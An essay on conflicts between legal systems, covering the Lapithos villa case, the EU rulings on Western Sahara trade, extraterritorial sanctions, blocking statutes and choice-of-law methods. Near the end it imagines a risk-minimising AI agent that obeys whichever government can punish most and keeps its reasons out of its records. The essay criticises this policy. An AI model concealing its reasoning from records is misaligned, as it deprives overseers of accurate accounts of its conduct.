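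### A house at Lapithos

Meletios Apostolides's family owned land with lemon trees at Lapithos, on the north coast of Cyprus, and fled in 1974. In 2002 David and Linda Orams, a British couple from Hove, bought part of the land, with a half-built house on it, from a Turkish Cypriot for £50,000. The seller had bought the plot from another Turkish Cypriot, who had reportedly left property behind in the south and received this land from the northern administration. According to the High Court, the Oramses spent another £160,000 on a villa, a swimming pool and a garden.

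The crossing between the two parts of the island opened in April 2003, and Apostolides went to see the property. In October 2004 he introduced himself to Linda Orams, and later that month he sued the couple in Nicosia, in the part of the island that the Republic of Cyprus controls.

A process server from the Nicosia court handed her the papers at the villa. The papers were in Greek, which she could not read, and gave the couple ten days to respond. Her lawyer reached the court on the day it gave judgment against them in their absence. The court ordered the couple to demolish the villa, pool and fence, hand over the land, and pay damages and rent.

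Each authority gave its own answer about who owned the land:

- Under the northern administration's law, the seller was the registered owner, so the couple had bought a house with a valid deed.
- Under the Republic's law, property rights in the north survived the invasion, so Apostolides was the owner and the couple were trespassers. The Nicosia judge held that their good faith was no defence.
- The European Court of Human Rights had not considered this plot, but the Nicosia judge relied on *Loizidou*, under which owners such as Apostolides kept their title.

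The Republic's police could not carry out the order in Lapithos. But the couple had a home in England, where an EU regulation then in force made civil judgments from other member states enforceable. Mr Justice Jack refused to enforce the Cypriot judgment. When Cyprus joined the EU in 2004, a protocol suspended EU law in the areas its government did not effectively control, and he took the suspension to cover judgments about land there.

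The Court of Appeal in London asked the EU's own court for a ruling. In the European Court of Justice's *Meletis Apostolides v David Charles Orams and Linda Elizabeth Orams* (2009), the judges took Apostolides's side on every point. Their reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. The protocol suspends EU law in the north, and judges should read such exceptions narrowly. The Nicosia court sits in the south, so its judgments travel like any others, even when they concern northern land.
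2. Disputes over land belong to the courts of the member state where the land lies. Everyone in the case accepted that Lapithos lies in the Republic's territory. Which of its courts hears the case is the Republic's own affair.
3. A court may refuse to enforce a judgment that manifestly breaches a fundamental principle of its own legal order, but the English court had named no such principle.
4. Difficulty in carrying out the judgment in the north does not make it unenforceable elsewhere.

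The European judges worked from the agreed premise that Lapithos belongs to the Republic, and never examined who owned the plot. The Republic's title to the territory largely decided the case. Effective control affected only how much Apostolides could collect there.

Back in London, the couple argued that enforcement would damage the peace process. The Court of Appeal's *Apostolides v Orams & Ors* (2010) sets out their figures. Greek Cypriots claimed 78% of the property in the north, where tens of thousands of foreigners owned property and almost 10,000 British citizens lived. The couple also quoted Kofi Annan, who had warned in 2005, as UN secretary-general, that a wave of property lawsuits seriously threatened reconciliation. He had added that the Turkish Cypriot authorities were threatening to arrest people who served court summonses.

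The argument failed. Cyprus Mail's *Orams must demolish villa and return land to Greek Cypriot refugee* reports that the ruling was final. The Turkish Cypriot authorities rejected it, but The Irish Times' *Legal ruling on villa may affect Irish owners* reports that an English court could order the sale of the couple's home in Britain to pay Apostolides. His costs alone came to an estimated €1 million. The Court of Appeal ruled in January 2010, and the Strasbourg court decided *Demopoulos* less than two months later. So a displaced owner who wanted money from Turkey had to go first to a commission in the north, while an owner whose land had been bought by someone with assets elsewhere in the EU could sue the buyer in Nicosia.

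The Republic has since turned to criminal law. In June 2026 a court in Nicosia sentenced a Ukrainian man to two and a half years in prison for advertising homes built on Greek Cypriot land. He lived in Limassol, where the Republic has police. Cyprus Mail's *Ukrainian national gets two-and-a-half-year sentence for property usurpation* (2026) reports that he pleaded guilty to all 18 charges. Politis' *Κακουργιοδικείο Λευκωσίας* adds that he promoted the developments on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube for an estate agency in Kyrenia. The charges required only that he knew, or reasonably should have known, that the registered owners had not consented.

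A Hungarian estate agent was sentenced to three and a half years in prison that December. Cyprus Mail's *Man jailed for advertising, selling pre-1974 Greek Cypriot property* (2026) reports that he admitted 22 charges after selling seven flats worth about €800,000 and buying two others. Politis' *Στη φυλακή για 3,5 χρόνια ο Ούγγρος κτηματομεσίτης για σφετερισμό ελληνοκυπριακών περιουσιών* (2026) reports that the Republic's Law Office called the case the first trial there of an individual who had actively taken part in buying and selling Greek Cypriot property of this kind.

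These cases extend the risk well beyond the buyer. The Ukrainian's offence was describing homes online and encouraging people to buy them, which many businesses now use software to do.

### Trade with Western Sahara

Trade in produce such as melons and tomatoes raises the same question as houses, on a larger scale. Morocco controls most of Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony on the Atlantic coast. The Polisario Front, a movement that seeks an independent state there, has fought Morocco's claim since the 1970s. In 2019 the EU made two agreements with Morocco, on farm produce and on fishing, that also applied to Western Sahara. Polisario challenged them, and in October 2024 the EU's top court upheld a lower court's decision to annul the EU's approval of both.

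The European Court of Justice's *Western Sahara* (2024), the court's summary of its judgments, explains why an agreement between the EU and Morocco could apply to Western Sahara only with the consent of its people. Western Sahara is a separate territory from Morocco, with its own right to self-determination. Under an ordinary principle of treaty law, an agreement between two parties cannot bind a third without its consent, and the people of Western Sahara are the third party here.

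The European Commission had consulted the territory's current residents, but most of them do not belong to the people of Western Sahara, a large part of which has lived in exile in Algeria since the 1970s. The court held that the right to consent belongs to that people, not to the territory's current population. A rule that required outsiders to follow the residents' wishes would let a state manufacture the consent it needs by moving its own citizens into the territory.

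The court did not insist on a signature, however. Outsiders may presume the people's consent if an agreement meets two conditions:

1. It imposes no obligations on the people.
2. It gives them a specific, tangible, substantial and verifiable benefit from the use of the territory's natural resources, in proportion to how heavily the agreement exploits them.

If both conditions hold, an objection from a movement that presents itself as the people's representative is not enough by itself to defeat the presumption of consent. But legitimate representatives may go to court to show that an agreement does not meet the conditions. The judges could not presume consent to the 2019 agreements because, although these imposed no obligations on the Sahrawi people, they gave them no benefit, not even a financial contribution for the fish and the farmland.

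Presumed consent keeps one movement from vetoing every transaction, including those that Sahrawis would welcome. But it also lets the two parties to a deal decide what the Sahrawis would have wanted, at least until somebody sues. The court heard Polisario in the people's interest but treated its refusal as inconclusive. That is defensible, since no vote has established whom the Sahrawis want as their representative, but it leaves them with no reliable way to refuse a deal in advance.

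Verfassungsblog's *Whose Consent?* (2024) notes that the court had never before annulled an EU act for violating international law. The court limited the immediate effect by keeping the farm agreement in force for another twelve months. The fishing agreement had already expired. On the same day, the court ruled that labels on melons and tomatoes from the territory must give Western Sahara alone as the country of origin, without mentioning Morocco, to avoid misleading shoppers.

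*Sahara occidental*, an article on the news site Afrik that sharply criticises the deal, reports that the European Commission negotiated a new arrangement with Morocco in five days in September 2025. The EU has applied it provisionally since 3 October, the day before the old agreement's twelve-month extension ran out. Produce now carries the name of one of two Moroccan administrative regions, Laâyoune-Sakia El Hamra or Dakhla-Oued Eddahab, instead of "Western Sahara". A Commission official told members of the European Parliament that this required an exception to the general rule on country-of-origin labelling and resulted from negotiations with Morocco.

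The names follow Morocco's division of the territory, and most shoppers will not know that Dakhla lies outside Morocco's recognised borders. Such a label seems unlikely to satisfy a judgment in which the court was concerned about misleading people, even though an informed shopper could tell from it where the tomatoes grew.

In November 2025, opponents in the European Parliament fell one vote short of the absolute majority they needed to block the labels. A second Afrik article, *Sahara occidental : le mur du droit ne cède pas*, reports that only 189 of the 624 members who voted supported the Commission's measure, and that Polisario filed a new lawsuit against the arrangement on 28 December. *Accord agricole Maroc–UE*, published by the Moroccan site Le360, instead presents the vote as confirming the EU's commitment to the arrangement and predicts that the lawsuit will fail.

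Meanwhile, diplomacy had shifted towards Morocco. In October 2025 the Security Council adopted resolution 2797, which takes Morocco's proposal for autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty as the basis for negotiations. It still calls for a solution that both sides accept and that provides for the self-determination of the people of Western Sahara. The resolution makes autonomy under Morocco more likely, but it does not transfer title or supply the consent that the EU's court found missing.

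The farm arrangement was still provisional a year later. In July 2026 the Commission dismissed complaints against it (Africa Intelligence, 2026, *Brussels defends agricultural deal despite Spanish petition*). The European Parliament then postponed its ratification vote after a crisis over Ceuta, a Spanish city on the African coast, soured relations with Morocco (García, 2026, *Ceuta frena el acuerdo UE-Marruecos sobre productos del Sáhara Occidental*). García expected a very close result. In November Kajsa Ollongren, the secretary-general of the EU's diplomatic service, renewed support for the UN process (Kasraoui, 2026, *EU Backs UN-Led Political Process on Western Sahara*).

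### The 2024 opinion on the occupied Palestinian territory

The International Court of Justice addressed the duties of outsiders again in July 2024, when it advised that Israel's continued presence in the occupied Palestinian territory is unlawful. It said that other states must not recognise the resulting situation as legal or help to maintain it, and that in their dealings with Israel they must distinguish between its own territory and the territory it occupies.

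The court said this means that states should not make treaties in which Israel claims to act for the occupied territory, or place or run their embassies in a way that recognises its presence there. They should avoid economic or trade dealings concerning the territory that may entrench that presence. They must also take steps to prevent trade and investment that help maintain the situation. Most of the list resembles the one for Namibia, but the last item matters more to private companies, because a government can hardly prevent trade without regulating the people who do it. Slovenia and Spain, for instance, moved in 2025 to ban imports from Israeli settlements.

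Advisory opinions do not bind states as judgments do, and Israel rejected this one. But the duties it describes do not depend on the opinion, and a government that disagrees has to explain why the court misread the law.

The word "entrench" leaves room for judgment. Buying olive oil from a Palestinian farmer near Nablus hardly entrenches Israel's presence, even if the oil leaves through an Israeli checkpoint and the exporter pays a fee. Financing a factory in a settlement probably does. A road used by both settlers and Palestinian patients going to hospital is much harder to classify.

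For Western Sahara, the EU's court instead asked whether the people entitled to the territory had consented or received a sufficient benefit. An arrangement could pass that test and still entrench the occupier. For example, a tomato company might pay for Sahrawi clinics, including some in the Algerian camps, and also build housing for thousands of workers from Morocco. The Sahrawis might get a proportionate benefit from the tomatoes, while the new housing would make a future vote on independence harder to win.

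### Acts that serve residents and acts that strengthen a claim

Lawyers tend to distinguish acts that serve the inhabitants from acts that consolidate the claim of whoever controls the territory. Outsiders may generally give effect to a birth certificate, but not to a treaty in which the occupier signs away the territory's fishing rights. The distinction is useful because it lets outsiders shun the government without shunning the inhabitants. But the two kinds of act can overlap, because a government also consolidates its claim by serving the inhabitants well.

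An outsider can sometimes rely on a document from occupied territory as evidence of a fact without accepting the issuing authority's claim to sovereignty. A foreign school can accept a certificate from an occupied town as evidence that a girl passed her mathematics exam, and a hospital can rely on a local death certificate in the same way. This works less well when the document creates a right instead of recording a fact, as a land register often does.

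Suppose North conquered the town and the homeowner already owned her house before the invasion. Registering it keeps her from losing her home, and ignoring the registration would mainly hurt her, so her case looks rather like the marriages in Namibia. Now suppose the previous owner fled and North's land office sold her the house. She files the same form at the same counter, but registering the house helps to complete the previous owner's dispossession, as at Lapithos. An agent that classified requests by type ("land registration") would treat both cases alike. To tell them apart, it would need to know who lived in the house before.

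One registration barely helps North, but ten thousand give it a working land register that banks and buyers trust, even if every applicant has a sympathetic case. None of these courts has said how an outsider should weigh that effect against the interests of the person at the counter. If the agent refuses to help her because of what ten thousand other people might do, she loses out because of a policy aimed at North.

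## When one state's law reaches into another

Two states' laws can conflict even where, unlike in the homeowner's case, no border is disputed. In 2018, a German telephone company had to decide whether to cut off service to a bank in Hamburg because the United States had put the bank on a sanctions list. The American sanctions were an example of extraterritorial law, a state's law applied to conduct outside its territory. EU law also applied to the bank's telephone service, and it conflicted with the sanctions.

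### Five grounds for regulating conduct

States usually justify applying their law to a case with foreign elements on one of five grounds:

- **Territory.** A state regulates what happens inside its borders. Article 113-2 of the French penal code treats an offence as committed in France if any one of its elements took place there.
- **Nationality.** A state regulates its own citizens wherever they are. Under the UK's Bribery Act 2010, prosecutors can charge a British citizen who pays a bribe abroad.
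- **Effects.** A state regulates foreign conduct that causes harm at home. The US Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982 leaves foreign conduct open to American competition law if it has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on American commerce.
- **Protection of the state.** Article 6 of Turkey's 1926 penal code let Turkish courts try a foreigner arrested in Turkey for a serious offence committed abroad "to the prejudice of Turkey or of a Turkish subject". The words about Turkish subjects go further than protecting the state, and other countries objected more to that part.
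- **Universal crimes.** Some crimes are so grave that any state may try them. Germany's Code of Crimes against International Law (2002) covers genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes even when they have no link to Germany.

The grounds often overlap. If a British manager bribes an official in Milan, Italy can prosecute her because she acted on its territory, and Britain can prosecute her because she is a British national. International law has no general ranking of the five grounds to settle which state's law comes first.

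### The Lotus

On 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer Lotus hit the Turkish collier Boz-Kourt on the high seas and cut it in two, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer of the watch, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison. France protested, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice.

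France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law permitting the prosecution, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule prohibited it. The judges divided equally in 1927, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

The court distinguished enforcing a law abroad from applying it at home to foreign events. A state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. On its own territory, it has wide discretion to judge what people did elsewhere, limited only by specific prohibitions. So a Turkish warship could not have sent an officer aboard the Lotus to investigate at sea, but Turkish police could arrest Demons once he came ashore. The court also treated the Turkish ship on which the deaths happened as Turkish territory. It concluded that France and Turkey could both prosecute.

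Loder, the court's former president, objected in *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder* to the idea that a state may do anything that no treaty or custom forbids. He thought that one state's criminal law cannot bind a foreigner in another country, because that country is independent. He accepted exceptions, such as crimes against a state's security, but only where states had generally come to accept them.

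Lawyers still argue about whether *Lotus* means that states may do whatever international law does not forbid. On a narrower reading, Turkey won because the collision had effects on its ship, so the broad statement about freedom was unnecessary. I find the narrower reading more persuasive as an account of what states now do. When a government defends an extraterritorial law, it nearly always cites one of the five grounds. It would not need to if the absence of a prohibition were enough. States have also reversed the result for collisions. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows only the ship's flag state or the accused's own state to prosecute, so Turkey could not try Demons today.

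Neither reading helps someone when two states order them to do opposite things, because under both readings each state can have a good ground for its law.

### How American courts limit American law

Since international law gives states so much freedom to apply their laws abroad, most of the limits come from national courts interpreting their own countries' statutes. American judges have used three tests, and each requires them to know different things.

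The first is a presumption that Congress legislates only for the United States. Hawkins (2016) quotes the Supreme Court's formulation, under which federal laws apply only domestically unless Congress has clearly expressed a different intention. The leading case is *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016). The European Community and 26 of its member states had accused an American tobacco company of joining a money-laundering scheme with drug traffickers, and sued under RICO, an American statute against organised crime. The justices set out two steps:

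1. Does the statute give a clear, affirmative indication that it applies abroad? If it does, the presumption no longer stands in the way.
2. If it does not, what is the statute's "focus", and did the conduct relevant to that focus happen in the United States? If it did, the case is domestic even if other conduct happened abroad.

In an earlier case, the court had held that the focus of a securities statute was purchases and sales of securities in the United States. Investors who had bought shares in Australia therefore could not sue under it, even though they alleged that part of the deception took place in Florida.

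*Throwback Thursday* (2026) recounts that the court in *RJR Nabisco* held that two of RICO's criminal provisions apply abroad to the same extent as the underlying offences, but that private plaintiffs must show an injury to their business or property in the United States. The European plaintiffs lost because they had given up their claims for domestic injuries.

A judge applying this test needs to know what the statute says and where the relevant events happened, but doesn't need to know any foreign law. The test therefore prevents some conflicts by keeping American statutes from applying abroad, but it cannot resolve a conflict once Congress has clearly chosen to apply a statute there. *RJR Nabisco and the Runaway Canon* similarly criticizes the Supreme Court for giving judges a clear structure for applying the presumption but no comparable guidance for cases in which it is rebutted. The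 article also cites Lea Brilmayer's complaint that the second step leaves judges to decide which domestic contacts count.

The second test does take foreign law into account. In *Timberlane Lumber Co. v. Bank of America* (1976), an Oregon company alleged that the bank and others had conspired to keep it out of the Honduran timber trade. The federal appeals court for the western states told judges to check that the conduct affected American foreign commerce and was serious enough to violate competition law. They should then decide whether American interests were strong enough relative to other nations' interests to justify applying American law. The court listed seven factors, including the degree of conflict with foreign law, the parties' nationality, where the effects were greatest, and whether the parties meant to harm American commerce.

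Critics say this approach leads judges to favour their own state, though it seems fair to both. In *Laker Airways v. Sabena* (1984), Judge Malcolm Wilkey, the best-known critic, reviewed earlier decisions and found none in which a court had declined jurisdiction when more than a trivial American interest was at stake. Even unprejudiced judges can favour their own state. An American judge must obey Congress and has no authority to rule that its policy matters less than Honduras's. She hears the American interest argued by a party's lawyers, while the foreign government may send a short brief or nothing. The interests also have no common unit, so the weights she chooses are hard to check.

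There are counterexamples. The court dismissed the *Timberlane* case itself in 1984, though in that case it thought the effect on American commerce was slight. In 2021 an appeals court threw out a claim against Chinese companies that had fixed the price of vitamin C, because it accepted that Chinese law had required the price-fixing.

The third test is much narrower and finds a conflict only when a party cannot obey both states' laws. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), several American states and private plaintiffs accused London reinsurers of conspiring to restrict the insurance that American businesses could buy. The reinsurers replied that British law regulated their market and allowed what they had done. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court found no true conflict between the two countries' laws, because British law did not require the reinsurers to do anything that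 American law prohibited.

Under this test, the judge needs to know only whether the foreign law made it impossible to comply with American law. The judge doesn't have to weigh interests, and the outcome is much easier to predict. But Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought the test used the wrong definition of a conflict. Lawyers ordinarily say that two laws conflict when they give different answers to the same question, and Britain's decision to let the reinsurers cooperate was as much a policy as America's decision to forbid it. Under the majority's test, the stricter state's law always prevails over the more permissive state's.

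The test also gives foreign governments a reason to replace permissions with commands. Under *Hartford Fire*, a law that allows a country's companies to trade with Iran does not conflict with American sanctions, but a law that forbids them to stop trading because of those sanctions may.

### Telephone lines for an Iranian bank

In 1996 the EU adopted a blocking statute, a law that forbids people to comply with named foreign laws, in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. After Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, the EU updated the statute to cover the sanctions he was restoring. These included secondary sanctions, which can penalize foreigners for doing business with listed parties even when the business has no connection with the United States.

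*Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, is the main judgment on the statute. Bank Melli, an Iranian state-owned bank, had a branch in Germany and bought its telephone and internet connections from Telekom. The bank had always paid on time, and the German court thought it could not do business in Germany without the connections. Telekom's parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States.

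The sanctions returned on 5 November 2018. Eleven days later, Telekom cancelled the bank's contracts with immediate effect and did the same to at least four other listed companies with links to Iran. After a Hamburg court ordered Telekom to respect the notice periods, the company sent a second notice that ended the bank's contracts on the earliest possible date and gave no reasons.

The EU judges held that the blocking statute applied even though Telekom had received no order from an American authority. Sanctions often work through the threat of punishment alone, so a ban on obeying only direct orders would miss most of the compliance the EU wanted to stop.

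The EU court also held that Telekom could end the contracts without giving reasons, as German law allows. A cancellation is illegal only if its purpose is to comply with the sanctions. Under the ordinary German rule, the bank would have had to prove that this was Telekom's motive, although Telekom held the evidence, which might be a business secret. The court therefore ruled that if all the evidence before the national court suggests at first sight that a company was complying with American sanctions, the company has to prove that it was not. The bank could point to the timing and to the other four cancellations, but the EU court left the Hamburg judges to assess them.

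A company that does want to comply can escape in two ways:

1. It can ask the European Commission for authorisation in advance. It has to show that disobeying the sanctions would seriously damage its own interests or the EU's. The Commission considers, for example, whether the company might go bankrupt, whether American authorities are already investigating it, and whether it could reasonably reduce the damage.
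2. It can argue in court that reviving the contract would have disproportionate effects on it. The judges weigh the purposes of the blocking statute against how likely the company is to lose money and how much. Telekom had apparently never applied for authorisation, and the EU court said that this was relevant.

The second escape brings back the weighing of interests that *Hartford Fire* had avoided. A German court must now weigh a European policy against a European company's fear of American punishment.

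A law that depends on motive is also easy to evade. A company breaks the law if it drops an Iranian customer because of American sanctions, but not if it does so because the account is unprofitable, so a careful compliance department will find a way to show that the account is unprofitable. It is also doubtful whether this is a true conflict, since a company with an independent reason to leave can satisfy both authorities. The conflict is clearest for a company that wants to keep the customer and has failed to get permission from either side.

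### China's orders against foreign sanctions

China's commerce ministry issued blocking rules in January 2021, and the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law followed that June. In March 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, added regulations to implement that law. It went further in April 2026 with Decree 835. Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) reports that the decree has 20 articles and covers foreign measures that violate international law and harm China's interests or those of its citizens and organisations. China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations to Systematize Framework Against Foreign Extraterritorial Overreach* (2026) lists the decree's main tools as injunctions against carrying out the foreign measures, a "malicious entity list", and civil remedies.

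Decree 835 is itself partly extraterritorial. Regfollower reports that it lets China claim jurisdiction over activities with an "appropriate connection" to the country. That phrase could cover many activities, and Chinese officials will decide which ones qualify.

The first blocking order followed soon after, on 2 May 2026, when China's Ministry of Commerce ordered people not to recognise, implement or comply with US sanctions on five refineries. China buys about nine-tenths of Iran's exported oil, by the US Treasury's estimate, and small independent refineries process much of it. CTILS's *Ministry of Commerce Issues Blocking Order Against U.S. SDN Sanctions* describes how the Treasury had warned banks on 28 April that they could face sanctions for handling payments involving the five refineries, which it had already listed. According to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and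 Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026), the order binds Chinese people and companies, the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, and foreign nationals in China.

A foreign bank's subsidiary in Shanghai could therefore face American sanctions for processing a refinery's payment and Chinese penalties for refusing it. Squire Patton Boggs' *China issues its first blocking order* (2026) advises a company in this position to consider asking China for an exemption or the United States for a licence. Fortune (2026) reports that China may grant an exemption if compliance would cause exceptional hardship or inconvenience, and that some banks can avoid the problem by paying in yuan, which American authorities find harder to see. Paying in yuan makes the American sanctions harder to enforce without reconciling the two laws.

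### The International Criminal Court's email

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries individuals for crimes such as genocide and war crimes. The United States has never joined it and objects to its investigations of Americans and Israelis. In February 2025 Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on the court's officials, and the administration began with Karim Khan, who was the court's prosecutor at the time. OFAC, the Treasury office that runs the sanctions list, added the court's president, Tomoko Akane, in August 2026 (*International Criminal Court-related Designations; Venezuela-related Designation*, 2026).

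Khan used a Microsoft email account for his work. American companies may not provide services to people on the sanctions list, but the court, a customer in the Netherlands, needed its prosecutor to be able to read his messages. Khan reported losing access to the account. In a statement reproduced in Finansavisen's *Europa bekymret* (2025), Microsoft confirmed that the sanctioned official was disconnected from its services and said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to this. Microsoft also said it never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but it did not say who disconnected the official.

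Many news reports, including Finansavisen's, nevertheless presented the disconnection as Microsoft's act. The company denied this, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026). A later claim, that Microsoft had ended its cooperation with the court altogether, has even less support. Aliyeva's *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* repeats it from the Russian news agency TASS, whose source was a defence lawyer who works at the court. The article quotes neither Microsoft nor the court. Cybernews reports that the court switched from Microsoft's office software to openDesk, a German product, so the lawyer may have been describing the court's decision to stop using Microsoft.

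On 9 October 2026 the United States put the International Criminal Court itself on its sanctions list. Steptoe's *Understanding U.S. Sanctions Against The International Criminal Court* (2026) describes four licences that soften the effect. One gives people 180 days to wind down their dealings with the court, and another allows some telecommunications and enterprise software. Peter Harrell, a sanctions scholar quoted in Cybernews, thinks the exemption for email, hosting and video calls is meant to avoid giving Europeans another reason to abandon American technology.

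The EU could add the American order to its blocking statute, which would forbid European companies to comply. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court called for the EU to do this immediately in its *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026), and Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, argued that the Commission should act before the wind-down licence expires on 7 April 2027. Anews' *EU Comission prepares for all scenarios to protect ICC amid US sanctions* (2026) reports that in December the EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, declined to say whether the EU would do so. The Commission had published a notice to reassure European suppliers that they should keep serving the court.

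Until the EU acts, a European supplier that stops serving the court does not violate the blocking statute, so most suppliers do not yet face a true conflict. If the EU does act, an American technology company could face a conflict within its own corporate group, because its Irish subsidiary would have to ignore sanctions that its American parent has to obey.

### Obeying whoever can punish most

Companies with no legal duty to follow American sanctions often follow them anyway. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the International Criminal Court, told NPR that her Dutch and Canadian credit cards were cancelled after the United States sanctioned her (*What life under U.S. sanctions looks like for one ICC judge*, 2026). She also said that AXA, the French company that insures the court's staff, refuses to pay her medical claims, although American law does not require this. She called the refusal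 a business decision and spoke of "massive overcompliance by companies".

A company might decide this way if it compares the expected loss from disobeying each authority, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by the resulting loss. Germany's maximum fine for violating the blocking statute was €500,000. Deutsche Telekom's turnover in 2018 was roughly €76 billion, half of it American. Even if the German fine were certain, any chance above about 1 in 76,000 of losing the American half would outweigh it. This overstates the difference, since turnover is not profit and a German court can also revive the contract, but the gap is so large that correcting for these would hardly change the decision.

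Banks also risk large penalties for violating American sanctions. BNP Paribas, a French bank, agreed in 2014 to pay almost $9 billion for doing so, and most dollar payments pass through banks in the United States, where officials can trace them. Refusing one judge's transfer costs a bank almost nothing, so when it is unsure whether the sanctions cover a payment, it refuses.

An AI agent that minimised legal risk would make the same calculation. In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only as a prediction of what courts will do to him. This agent would reason the same way, but more diligently. It would obey the United States over Germany in Telekom's position, and it would register the homeowner's house with North because North's police can reach her. It might also learn to keep its reasons out of its records, since under *Bank Melli*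 a log entry mentioning American sanctions would be evidence against the agent's owner.

A company can defend this policy because it owes its shareholders protection from ruin. The policy is harder to defend in an agent that people in many countries rely on, because any government could then control the agent's conduct by raising its penalties. South has no police in the town, but if it threatened to arrest the developer's employees at its airports, the agent would refuse to register houses in the town. North could respond with a larger threat, and the homeowner's registration would then depend on which government had threatened the developer most recently.

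## How courts choose which legal system governs a case

When a private dispute has links to several countries, judges use choice-of-law rules to decide which country's law governs it. An agent that obeys whoever can punish it most chooses between legal systems by comparing threats instead.

These are the oldest rules for choosing between legal systems. Medieval Italian cities each had their own statutes, and merchants and heirs moved between cities. The jurist Bartolus, whose fourteenth-century treatise appeared in English in 1914, considered an Englishman who died owning property in both England and Italy, when English custom favoured the eldest son. Bartolus thought that a rule worded "the property passes to the firstborn" concerned property and covered only what was in England, while "the firstborn succeeds" concerned a person and might also cover what was in Italy. Later lawyers ridiculed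 this test, but they kept asking how far each place's law should reach.

Choice-of-law rules cover matters such as contracts, accidents and inheritance. They are little help with sanctions, because judges generally refuse to enforce another state's public law.

### Classify, connect, apply

Once a court has decided that it may hear a case, its judges usually take three steps:

1. They classify the dispute, for example as one about a contract, an accident or land.
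2. They look up the connecting factor for that class, meaning the fact that ties a case to a country. For land it is the land's location.
3. They apply the law of that country, even if it is foreign.

Judges have some discretion in finding connecting factors such as a person's habitual residence, as *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* points out. They also have some discretion in how they classify a case. In *Levy v. Daniels' U-Drive* (1928), a Connecticut company rented out a car, and the customer crashed it in Massachusetts and injured his passenger. Of the two states, only Connecticut made rental companies liable for their customers' driving. If the court had classified the case as an accident case, Massachusetts law would have governed it and the passenger would have lost. The Connecticut court classified it as a contract case because the company had rented out the car in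 Connecticut, so Connecticut law applied and the passenger won.

In *Notes on Methods and Objectives in the Conflict of Laws* (1959), the American law professor Brainerd Currie dismissed the *Levy* reasoning as gymnastics. He thought judges resorted to such devices because the rules applied regardless of what each state's law was for, and so kept producing results no sensible judge would accept.

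### One injury, four methods

In 1968 the vice-president of Offshore Rental, a California company that leased oil-drilling equipment, visited Continental Oil in Louisiana, where Continental negligently injured him on its premises. Continental compensated him, and Offshore Rental then sued it in California for $5 million for the loss of his services. Louisiana did not let a company sue over an injury to a key employee, but an old California statute about injuries to servants arguably did. The Supreme Court of California decided the case in *Offshore Rental Co. v. Continental Oil Co.* (1978). Different methods of choosing the governing law give different results on these facts.

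The simplest method is to apply the law of the place where the event occurred. Kaylor was in Louisiana, so Offshore loses. A judge needs to know very little to use this method, but the place can be unclear when someone acts in one state and causes harm in another. In *Bernhard v. Harrah's Club* (1976), a Supreme Court of California case, a Nevada casino kept serving two Californians who were obviously drunk. On their drive home, they hit a motorcyclist in California. American courts had traditionally located a wrong where the injury happened, which would mean California. But the casino argued that any wrong took place in Nevada, and the court also called Nevada "the place of the wrong".

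In 1849 the German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny proposed that every legal relationship has a seat, the legal system to which it belongs by its nature. The judge looks for the seat without asking which state's law is better. In *Globalizing Savigny*, Michaels writes that this approach has become the European paradigm again after a crisis in the 1960s and 1970s, and that one of its attractions is neutrality between legal systems. A modern follower of Savigny would almost certainly place the seat of Offshore's claim in Louisiana. The trial judge in California used a similar American test and found that Offshore's residence was the only significant contact outside Louisiana. Savigny himself would have applied California law, because he made an exception, which his followers mostly dropped, that wrongs are governed by the law of the court hearing the case.

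Currie wanted judges to begin with the purpose of each state's law, an approach called interest analysis. A judge asks what policy her own state's law is meant to serve, and whether the state's connection with the case gives it a legitimate interest in applying that policy. If necessary, she asks the same about the foreign state. When only the foreign state has an interest, she applies foreign law. When her own state has an interest, she applies its law, even if the foreign state has one too.

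The method's great strength is showing that many conflicts are false. In Currie's example, a married woman in Massachusetts guarantees her husband's debts to a merchant in Maine. Suppose Maine still bars wives from making such contracts and Massachusetts doesn't. Maine's law protects Maine wives, and Maine gains nothing by shielding a Massachusetts wife from a Maine merchant, so the judge can enforce the guarantee. Kay, in *The Entrails of a Goat*, describes a New Jersey court that considered Iowa's guest statute, which restricted passengers' lawsuits against their drivers. Iowa wanted to prevent suits by collusive or ungrateful passengers and to reduce litigation. The New Jersey judges thought these aims concerned Iowa residents, vehicles insured in Iowa and suits in Iowa courts, and the case involved none of these.

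Kaylor's injury is a harder case because California has an interest in protecting its employers and Louisiana has an interest in protecting businesses on its soil from excessive liability. Lawyers in this field call this a true conflict, although neither state orders anyone to do what the other forbids. Currie thought a California judge should apply California law. He called weighing one state's interests against another's "a political function of a very high order" and, like the later critics of *Timberlane*, thought judges should not do it.

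According to *Interest-oriented Analysis in International Conflict of Laws* (2009), many civil-law scholars reject such methods as a crude disguise for always applying the court's own law. This criticism of Currie is unfair for false conflicts but right for true ones, where a plaintiff can choose the law by choosing the court. Currie later softened his position and advised courts that found a conflict to reconsider whether their own state's policy had to apply so broadly.

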